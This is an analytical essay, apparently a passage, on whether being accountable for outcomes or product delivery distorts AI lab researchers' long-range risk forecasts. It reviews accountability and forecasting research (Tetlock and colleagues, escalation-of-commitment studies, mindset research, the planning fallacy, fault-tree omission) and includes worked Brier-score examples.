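# Does accountability for outcomes make AI lab researchers worse long-range risk forecasters?

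## What does the question mean, and what would answer it?

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their judgements or results to someone who can reward or punish them. Social psychologists and management researchers have studied accountability for decades, partly because its effects vary so much. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, reviewed experiments in which accountable people gave better probability estimates, and others in which they became defensive or persisted with a failing course of action. The effects depend largely on who must answer to whom, and for what.

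At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them), the people who build a model also help to judge how it or its successors might cause great harm. Some of those judgements are long-range risk forecasts, which give probabilities for events, or list possible harms, five or more years away. The worry is that people who are accountable for outcomes will see such harms less clearly. Whether that is plausible depends on what "outcomes" means, because the word has two senses that are easily confused.

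### Accuracy, delivery and process

In forecasting research, outcome accountability means that an evaluator scores people on whether their forecasts come true. Inside a company, people who answer for outcomes usually answer for whether a product or model ships and succeeds. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe outcome accountability as a focus on people's effectiveness "in actually delivering outcomes", with little regard for how they got there. That wording covers both forecasts and products, but the two standards can conflict. Suppose a researcher correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 5%. A judge of accuracy should reward the estimate, while a manager who wants the release may treat it as an obstacle. We can therefore learn little about staff who answer for a launch from experiments on scored forecasters alone. It helps to distinguish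 accountability for accuracy from accountability for delivery.

Accountability for accuracy seems to be rare in the labs. No frontier lab is known to grade its staff's long-range risk forecasts and reward them accordingly. The closest equivalent is a small outside website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which checks dated public predictions. By mid-August 2026 it had settled five of twelve predictions, four of them as misses. The misses included a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by OpenAI's, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site can damage a forecaster's reputation but doesn't determine anyone's pay, and both forecasts concern what AI can do rather than the harm it might cause.

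Accountability for delivery is much easier to find. In late 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and, NDTV reported, planned a daily call with the people responsible for the work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Palazzolo and Woo later reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that ChatGPT was close to one billion about seven months late. How a missed target affects individual employees is not public, so we can only infer how much pressure any one researcher is under.

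Under process accountability, an evaluator judges people on how they reached a judgement, whatever the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group inform the document. If things later go badly, staff who followed such a procedure carefully can show that they did.

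Patil and colleagues note that most workplaces mix these arrangements. One person may have to hit a launch date and also defend a risk assessment to a committee.

### Which researchers?

"Lab researchers" is also a loose label, because it covers people who are accountable for different things. Pretraining researchers run the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. They are presumably accountable mostly for how capable the next model is, while product staff are accountable for what customers get.

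Alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend, also have things to deliver, but of a different kind. Anthropic (2026) describes a public roadmap of safety goals on the page that tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. Under the same policy, the company publishes risk reports, which contain its arguments about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. A trust that oversees the company may ask for external review of these reports. The people who write them therefore face process accountability as well as delivery goals.

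Executives answer to the widest audience. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public benefit.

If delivery pressure made product staff understate risks and alignment staff overstate them, a survey that pooled the two groups might find an average effect of zero. A finding about "lab employees" in general is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was in the sample.

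### Three ways of being worse

Forecasts can suffer from bias, meaning the probabilities are too low or too high across the board, or from poor discrimination, meaning the things that happen don't get higher probabilities than the things that don't. A forecaster who halves the true probability of each of ten possible accidents still ranks them correctly, and a reader who knows the habit can double the numbers. But if the forecaster gives all ten the same probability, the reader can't tell which to prepare for, and no simple correction will help.

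Tetlock and Mellers use an example about nuclear weapons to separate forecasting skill from willingness to raise the alarm. Three analysts are equally good at telling countries that are building a bomb from countries that are not, but they differ in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. The one who needs little evidence catches nearly every builder but accuses many innocent countries, while the one who most wants to avoid false alarms misses builders. Tetlock and Mellers argue that accountability can only move people along this trade-off between false alarms and misses, unless it changes how they process information or what information they have. A lab that makes its staff more or less alarmed has therefore not necessarily changed how well they forecast.

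They also distinguish pressure that changes what analysts say from pressure that changes how they think. An employee might hold a well-founded private estimate of 10% and write 2% in a document that a manager will read. Readers lose the same information either way, but the remedies differ. An anonymous survey could recover the 10% from someone who is only being tactful, but not from someone who has come to believe the 2%.

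The last way a forecaster can be worse is by overlooking a failure mode, which is a specific way a system can go wrong. Forecasters give no probability to a failure mode they never think of, so scoring their forecasts won't reveal the omission. OpenAI's governance framework currently covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a list of 24. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's staff can imagine fewer risks, because the company wrote its framework to meet Californian and European laws on catastrophic or systemic risk, while the survey covered AI risks in general. The survey also left something out, since its scale measured harm to people and institutions but not to AI systems themselves.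 A fair test of imagination would ask OpenAI's staff and the surveyed experts the same open question and compare their lists.

### Why keeping score is not enough

Bias and discrimination have established measures. The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, added up over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2(f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecast of 75% for something that happens scores 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the true probabilities, so the score gives them no reason to overstate or understate them.

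Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between events that will happen and events that won't, for example by quoting the long-run average every time. It is also easy to look good when events are rare. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where a forecaster can be right just by predicting no rain every day.

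Forecasts of catastrophes are hard to evaluate because catastrophes are rare. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of independent questions, each about an accident whose true probability is 10%. One always says 2% and the other always says 10%. The first understates the danger by a factor of five, which is a serious error for anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards. The two forecasters' Brier scores are as follows.

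| Forecast | Score if the accident happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9208 | 0.0008 | 0.1928 |
| 10% | 1.6200 | 0.0200 | 0.1800 |
| Gap | 0.3008 | −0.0192 | 0.0128 |

On nine questions out of ten, no accident happens and the 2% forecaster gets the better score. On the tenth, the accurate forecaster gains more than they lost on the other nine. The expected gap of 0.0128 is small compared with how much the gap varies between questions. The gap has two possible values, 0.32 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.32 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.096.

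Averaging over n questions shrinks that noise to 0.096/√n. A common threshold for telling a real difference from luck is two standard errors. For the expected gap of 0.0128 to equal that, √n must be 2 × 0.096/0.0128 = 15, so n is 225. Even then, the observed gap has only about an even chance of clearing the threshold, and a four-in-five chance takes about 450 questions. With ten questions, there is a 35% chance that no accident happens and the 2% forecaster gets the better score.

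Rarer events require more questions. If a forecaster consistently understates the risk by a factor of five, the number of questions required at two standard errors is 25(1 − p)/p, where p is the true probability. At p = 1%, that is 2,475 questions.

Simulations with more ordinary questions gave similar results. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus drew true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster with noisy ones. The simulation used a different scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster whose estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the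 perfect one about 24% of the time.

Long-range questions about catastrophe will never come in such numbers. AI could not cause a disaster in 225 separate ways whose outcomes anyone could record by, say, 2035, and the possible ways are far from independent, because the same change in technology or regulation would make many of them more or less likely at once. The questions also take years to resolve. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts on threats to humanity from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in past tournaments. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first batch of the tournament's questions to resolve. The organisers hoped, among other things, to find out whether people who are accurate on short-range questions tend to hold particular views about the long range. This is a sensible but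 uncertain substitute for scoring long-range forecasts directly. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the methods that work best for short-term events may not work best for rare, slow ones, and that beyond some horizon political forecasting may be impossible for anybody.

### Four rival hypotheses

A direct test would take researchers with the same knowledge, randomly make some of them accountable for a release, and then collect private forecasts and lists of failure modes from everyone. A difference between the groups would show, without waiting for a catastrophe, that accountability for delivery shifts forecasts, but not which group was more accurate. No one has run such an experiment on lab staff. The existing evidence is indirect, and any interpretation of it has to consider four possibilities.

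Accountability for delivery may lower risk estimates, because a high estimate can delay a launch and few people want to delay their own. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an earlier version of the company's rules, a reader made this argument about chief executives, saying that one who declines to deploy a model might put the company at risk. Another reader disputed that account of what the executive decides under the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company's share prospectus was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". But a prospectus is a legal document for investors and a poor guide to what researchers privately expect. If accountability for delivery does lower risk estimates, the same person's estimates should fall after they move to a team with a launch to make.

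Accountability may instead raise risk estimates. People who answer for a product also answer for the damage it does, and missing a disaster hurts their reputation more than raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers call one excuse for inflated warnings the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. OpenAI acknowledges that, as a similar precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a rule for making decisions, but staff who work under it could easily carry the habit into their forecasts. Teams that exist because of a particular risk also have a motive to rate that risk as high.

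Responsibility for delivery may instead improve forecasts, because the people who must make a model work learn how it fails and see test results and incidents that outsiders do not. For example, Anthropic released an "external-facing version" of its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. If responsibility helps in this way, lab staff should discriminate better, especially on questions where inside information matters. They might still be biased, since someone can rank ten risks correctly and understate all of them. The advantage may also come from access rather than responsibility, in which case an outside reviewer with the same access and no launch to worry about might do just as well.

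Finally, accountability for delivery may have no effect once we remove selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joins or leaves them. People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may avoid the labs, or may join them for that reason. Outside samples have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. If selection explains the whole difference, lab staff and outsiders already differed before the staff were hired, and the job has not changed the staff's forecasts.

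## Does holding people to account improve their judgement?

Three of these four hypotheses assume that accountability changes what people believe, or at least what they say. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, often by telling some participants that they will have to explain their answers and promising the others anonymity. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the results and asked when accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it has no effect and when it worsens them.

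They found that accountability helps under fairly narrow conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reach their judgements than about any particular result. It helps if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that people must also respect the audience, and that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

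The reasoning is that people who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, while people who don't must prepare for objections from several directions and so look for weaknesses in their own view. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, accountability made participants less inclined to give too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew before seeing any evidence that they would have to justify their judgement.

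Caring about the answer is a poor substitute for accountability. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) point out in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that making a task more important to people has increased their overconfidence, while accountability has reduced it. We therefore can't assume that lab staff will judge AI risk well just because they think it matters.

### Conformity and self-justification

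In less favourable conditions, people tend to adopt the audience's view or defend a view they have already expressed. Tetlock and colleagues observed both responses in an experiment in which 325 people gave opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. The researchers promised some participants anonymity and told the rest to expect a taped conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know.

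Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before they rated the policies, and others rated the policies first. Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how far a writer recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. Someone who calls capital punishment barbaric and can't see why anyone disagrees scores 1. Someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scores 3. The average scores were as follows.

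| Audience | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views produced the most complex thinking, but only among people who had not yet taken a position. Among people who had already taken one, the same audience produced simpler thinking than anonymity did. This effect depended on expecting to defend the position, because taking a position first made no significant difference to anonymous participants.

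Everyone in the experiment learned about their audience before rating the policies, so advance warning was not enough. People also needed time to think before they committed to a view. A researcher who gives a quick risk estimate in a meeting and writes the justification a week later has had the warning, but did not have time to think before giving the estimate.

Participants who wrote down their thoughts before rating policies shifted their ratings towards the views of the partner they expected. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 5.48 if they expected a liberal partner, 4.36 if they expected a conservative one and 4.80 if they were anonymous. The shifts did not appear among people who hadn't written their thoughts first, and they shrank when the researchers took account of what participants had written. It seems that participants had partly persuaded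 themselves of the audience's view, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had thought that people might shift automatically, with little effort.

In the interview with Beck, Tetlock also described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone. An anonymous survey could recover these people's real opinions.

The experiment is limited as evidence about forecasting because it measured integrative complexity rather than accuracy, and opinions on capital punishment can't be scored against correct answers. The effects were also modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged about 2, below the 3 that coders gave for clearly seeing two sides.

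Most participants in Tetlock and colleagues' study were liberal, and liberals who expected to face a conservative were less self-critical than conservatives who expected to face a liberal. The researchers attributed this to the liberal climate around the study rather than to any difference in how liberals and conservatives think. A team that is nearly unanimous about AI risk might likewise feel little need to examine its position, whether it thinks the risk is negligible or enormous.

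Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from real agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to. J. Edward Russo and colleagues found that auditors and salespeople distorted information in favour of whichever option was ahead at the time. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a news release about the work, accountability reduced this distortion only among salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Auditors already justify their judgements as part of their job, so an experimenter's request to do so may have added little. Similarly, a lab's internal scrutiny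 might do little to change the forecasts of researchers who are used to peer review.

### Which conditions does a lab employee meet?

No one has measured these conditions inside a frontier lab, so we have to judge from what is public about how the labs work.

The condition that the audience's views be unknown looks hard to meet. When a chief executive declares a "code red" over a product, staff can guess that management would like the next release to go ahead, and those who conform to that wish will report lower risks. Conformity can also push estimates up when the audience is colleagues rather than managers. An alignment researcher whose colleagues all consider AI extremely dangerous knows that they would like to hear high estimates of risk.

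The labs do better on process. OpenAI requires staff to document why a risk is acceptable and Anthropic publishes risk reports, and both practices make staff explain their reasoning. Outside reviewers come closest to the ideal audience, as long as staff don't already know the reviewers' opinions. It is harder to say whether internal audiences care about accuracy. The committee that reads a risk assessment may well want it to be right, but also knows that a release decision depends on it.

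Timing is probably the biggest problem, because many employees give their views on long-range risk after years of building the technology. Taking the job was a kind of public commitment, and someone who has told friends and family that the work is worthwhile has a position to defend. This may not apply to a danger nobody at the company has discussed before, because staff have not yet taken sides on it. Staff could therefore think carefully about new risks but defensively about familiar ones.

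Lerner and Tetlock warn that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. If lab staff think outside critics don't understand the models, criticism might therefore harden their opinions, even without pressure from management.

Laboratory experiments also usually involve one audience, whereas lab employees may answer to managers, colleagues, regulators and the public. Tetlock told Beck that checks from several directions should in principle produce more complex thinking, though too many can produce "analysis paralysis". He also warned against drawing simple conclusions about the wider world from psychology experiments, because people outside the laboratory can influence the audiences that judge them. An AI company, for example, can lobby its regulators.

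### The case against accountability for results

A second group of experiments compares people who answer for how they decided (process accountability) with people who answer for how things turned out (outcome accountability). In most of these experiments, process accountability led to better judgement.

The best-known example concerns sunk costs, the money and effort that people have already spent and can't recover. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied people who could put more resources into a failing course of action. Participants accountable for how they made the decision committed fewer resources than participants accountable for the result. Since the result was the success of an investment, the study is closer to accountability for delivery than most research on forecasting is. If the finding carried over to AI labs, staff accountable for a model's success would be slow to accept evidence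 that they should abandon it.

A business simulation by Fox and Staw (1979) had a similar result. Decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as a failure. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible but did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability than Simonson and Staw had used.

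Other attempts to replicate work in this area have also had weak results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) only partly supports Staw's influential 1976 experiment on personal responsibility for failing decisions. Vieider had found that making people accountable reduced their tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments on this tendency and found no effect of either process or outcome accountability. Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, notes that research comparing process and outcome accountability has almost no independent replications. The hypothesis that accountability has no effect on lab staff therefore deserves more weight than the older reviews suggest.

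In a study closer to forecasting, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants for probability judgements about other people's attitudes. Process accountability improved calibration, while outcome accountability made the estimates scatter more. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how.

The Brier score shows what such noise costs. Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster's estimate is p plus a random error with an average of zero and a variance of v. The expected score is then

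2p(1 − p) + 2v.

The first term is the score a perfect forecaster would expect, and the second is the amount that noise adds to it. If the estimates scatter around the true probability with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, noise adds 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128 per question. A forecaster who always says 2% when the true probability is 10% adds the same amount to their expected score.

However, noise largely cancels out when people pool their estimates. If 20 forecasters make independent errors, averaging their probabilities cuts the expected squared error from noise to a twentieth, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. A company that pooled many private estimates could therefore tolerate some noise, but noise would be more of a problem in a forecast written by one or two people.

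Psychologists disagree about why process accountability tends to do better. Some suggest that answering for results is stressful because people can't fully control them. Sluga knows of only one study in this literature that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Others suggest that people who must explain their process look at more information. Dalla Via and colleagues found some support for this by tracking participants' eye movements, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people gathered. Markman and Tetlock found in an experiment that the kind of accountability also affected how people reacted to near misses.

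Patil and colleagues suggest that the experiments may have been biased against outcome accountability. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. Those under outcome accountability often had no interview and simply received a bonus for good results. Small changes in wording, such as from "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain", might also affect how people respond. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from respectful treatment.

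Patil and colleagues also point out that process accountability in these experiments was unusually vague. Participants knew they would have to explain their reasoning but not what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so they had to think of an approach that anyone could accept. Organisations usually tell people which procedures they expect, so an employee can follow the procedure and stop thinking, which is another form of conformity. OpenAI's list of four risk categories is a specific standard of this sort, and staff who assess all four properly have done what the framework requires even if the real danger is not on the list.

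The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people learn to make judgements from several clues. According to Patil and colleagues' summary, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on configural tasks, where people have to judge the clues together because the meaning of one depends on the others. Long-range risk forecasting involves both kinds of judgement. Working out how often a test misses a dangerous behaviour is mostly analytical, while judging whether several mildly worrying signs add up to a serious problem is more like a configural task. The experiment gives no reason to prefer process accountability for the second kind.

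Another problem with rewarding results outside the laboratory is that people can improve the measured result without improving their work. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, which harmed the company as a whole. Forecasters could similarly answer more easy questions, or agree with everyone else so that nobody stands out when the group is wrong.

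### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. In 2017, a team that included Tetlock and Mellers published a much longer experiment, which was part of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their probabilities until each question resolved.

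All forecasters in the main experiment first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened and to review their old mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each forecaster to one of three kinds of accountability.

Under outcome accountability, forecasters were judged only on accuracy. They received Brier scores as questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked.

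Forecasters under process accountability were judged only on how well they went about forecasting. They received a monthly score out of 100, and the researchers assured them that bad luck on a question would not lower it. Half of the score was based on activities that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written justifications for usefulness and for how well they applied the course. About 11 people rated each justification, without seeing the probability it supported.

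Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to accuracy and process. A separate group of forecasters was not accountable for anything. To compare the groups, the researchers averaged each group's probabilities and scored the averages on 135 questions.

| What counted | Regular feedback | Brier score of pooled forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier scores and rankings | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process | Both kinds of score | 0.30 |
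| Process | Process scores | 0.33 |
| Nothing | None | 0.41 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. Putting about 63% on the outcome that occurs gives a score of 0.28, about 59% gives 0.33, and about 55% gives 0.41. The process group was significantly less accurate than both the outcome and hybrid groups, the reverse of what the short experiments would lead us to expect.

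Individual forecasters under process accountability scored about 0.018 worse than those under outcome accountability, a smaller gap than the 0.05 for pooled forecasts. On another measure of accuracy, individuals in the two groups did not differ significantly. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

The pooled gap may be larger because outcome-accountable forecasters disagreed with one another more. For any set of forecasts on a yes-or-no question, the average individual Brier score equals the score of the averaged forecast plus twice the variance among the forecasters, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more. That explanation would fit Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's finding that outcome accountability makes individual judgements noisier. But the researchers used different statistical methods for individuals and groups, so the two gaps are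 not strictly comparable.

The outcome group's advantage also grew over time. Individuals under outcome and process accountability were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. The researchers suggest that people who were free to use any method learned by trial and error, while process accountability tied people to standard practice. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, so the standard practice wasn't bad. The process group had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines but was still less accurate than the outcome group.

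Process accountability had one benefit. Forecasters in the process group wrote more persuasive justifications and so helped more raters, even though their own forecasts were worse. Raters changed their forecasts 10.6% of the times they read a justification from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the raters' forecasts more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer came from.

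The unaccountable group's score of 0.41 is weak evidence that accountability helps, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between this group and the main experiment. They recruited its members through media coverage, set them fewer entry requirements and gave them no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap in scores, because outcome-accountable forecasters scored about the same with training (0.28) as without it (0.27).

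However, the unaccountable forecasters received no information about their results, so we can't tell whether the others did better because somebody was judging them or because they could see their mistakes. The same doubt applies to the comparison between outcome and process accountability. Forecasters in the process group learned how each question had turned out, but they did not get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended.

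### Why the tournament does not settle the matter for AI labs

The forecasters in the tournament had no reason to favour a particular answer. None of them was responsible for preventing a missile test, for example, or needed the probability of one to be low. Their audience wanted accuracy, so they could please it by being right. The researchers note that forecasters would have written funny explanations for an audience that rewarded humour. A manager who rewards a timely launch may likewise get arguments for launching. The tournament shows that people can forecast well while being judged by results, which is evidence against the idea that pressure over results always spoils judgement. But it did not test what happens when the desired result is a product release.

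Long-range forecasters also lack the feedback that seems to have helped in the tournament. A forecaster scored for accuracy three times a month would receive about 30 scores over the ten months. A researcher who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 will receive none before then, unless the catastrophe happens. The tournament researchers thought their results were most relevant to forecasts over 12 to 24 months. The early questions may be the best guide to longer horizons, because forecasters had had little chance to learn from their scores. On those questions, it made little difference whether forecasters were held accountable for accuracy or for process.

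Process accountability would also be difficult in a lab. The tournament's organisers could use three years of results to work out which habits went with accuracy. No lab can check its procedures for assessing catastrophic risk in this way, because too few catastrophes have happened. If the procedures are unsuitable, following them carefully could make forecasts worse. Sluga cites an experiment by Patil and colleagues in which people held to a process standard that didn't suit the task performed worse than people held accountable for outcomes.

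The finding about persuasive writing is also a reason for some caution about risk reports. People who write them have to explain their reasoning to critical readers, so the reports will probably be clear and well argued. But in the tournament, the people who wrote the most persuasive justifications belonged to the least accurate of the three accountable groups.

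## Does responsibility for delivery narrow the failures people imagine?

The tournament's organisers wrote the questions that forecasters answered. Lab staff who assess long-range risk have to come up with the questions as well as answer them, and accountability for a launch might narrow the range of failures they think of. Psychologists have found several effects that could contribute to this, though not in experiments on lab staff. Most of these effects also appear in people who aren't accountable for anything, so it is hard to say how much responsibility for delivery adds.

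### Planning and optimism

People who are still choosing a goal weigh its pros and cons, a frame of mind the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a deliberative mindset. Once they have chosen, they shift to an implemental mindset and plan how to reach the goal. Researchers can produce the deliberative mindset by asking participants to list the good and bad consequences of a decision, and the implemental mindset by asking them to plan the steps of a project.

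Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989) tested the idea by asking participants to control a light that they had no real influence over. When the light came on often, people in an implemental mindset thought they were controlling it, while people in a deliberative mindset did not. In *Effects of mindset on positive illusions* (Taylor and Gollwitzer, 1995), participants who had been deliberating felt more at risk than those who had been planning. They were also in a worse mood and thought less well of themselves.

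Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) summarise later findings that people in an implemental mindset tend to ignore peripheral information and to give advantages more weight than disadvantages. The first sign of an unexpected failure could easily look peripheral to someone busy with a launch. Both mindsets also carry over to unrelated tasks, so an employee who spends the morning scheduling a release might bring the same optimism to a risk assessment in the afternoon.

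It is less clear that planning itself causes the optimism. Taylor and Gollwitzer report that in the light experiment, people who were neither planning nor deliberating had a significantly stronger illusion of control than the deliberators, but only tended to have a weaker one than the planners. In the 1995 study, too, such people typically scored in between. At least part of the gap therefore arises because deliberation makes people more cautious than usual. If so, relieving a researcher of responsibility for a launch would remove only some of the optimism, and the researcher would also have to consider seriously whether the project should go ahead to remove the rest.

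The effect of planning on optimism may also depend on motivation. In the first study of *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, which had 151 participants, planners expected to complete their personal goals sooner than deliberators did. In the second, with 78 participants, the researchers varied how motivated people were to return a report, and the effect appeared only when motivation was low. Perhaps highly motivated people are optimistic whatever their mindset, in which case planning would add little to the optimism of lab staff who already badly want a project to succeed.

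Optimism can also be justified, but only for outcomes that depend on effort. Armor and Taylor (2003) sent students on a scavenger hunt and found that those in an implemental mindset expected to do better and did. Similarly, an engineer who expects to finish a set of safety tests may work harder and finish them, but expecting a model to be safe does not make it safer.

Applying this research to AI labs requires assuming that a mindset from a short exercise resembles the outlook of someone who has worked towards a release for months. It also requires assuming that people judge risks to the public as they judge risks to themselves, since Taylor and Gollwitzer asked participants about their own vulnerability. Both assumptions are plausible, but no research on lab staff directly supports either.

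### Optimistic schedules

People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only about 49 days on average.

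People may underestimate how long their own projects will take because they imagine a single plan and neglect how long similar tasks have taken before. Observers seem to avoid this error. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict how long someone else would need for a task, they tended to overestimate the time. This supports the idea that people are too optimistic about their own projects, but it also suggests that outside critics of a lab could be too pessimistic.

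Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguish an "inside view", which starts from the details of the plan, from an "outside view", which starts from the record of similar cases. Their example is a team writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

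The expert's estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's, even though the expert already had the relevant information. This is a problem for the hypothesis that lab staff forecast better because they know more. They may know about many earlier projects in which a safeguard arrived late or didn't work, and still not think of them when they assess their own.

The planning fallacy could raise or lower a researcher's risk estimates, depending on the question. Staff who underestimate how long a safeguard will take will be too confident of having it ready in time. But if they underestimate how long a dangerous capability will take to build, they will expect the danger too early, which raises their estimate of the harm by any fixed date, such as 2035.

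The outside view is also harder to apply to AI catastrophes than to schedules. Late projects are common enough that a lab can count them, but people disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of very capable AI. People also tend to lose confidence as the time to perform gets closer, so a team might be fairly realistic about next month's release but still be overconfident about a system ten years away.

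### The car that will not start

The clearest evidence on missing failure modes comes from an experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and described again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). It used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start, and the full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

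The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by starting failures and to say how many were due to each branch. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of the six main branches. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% in the starting, ignition and mischief branches. If students who didn't see those three branches had noticed what was missing, they would have put the sum, about 46.8%, under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

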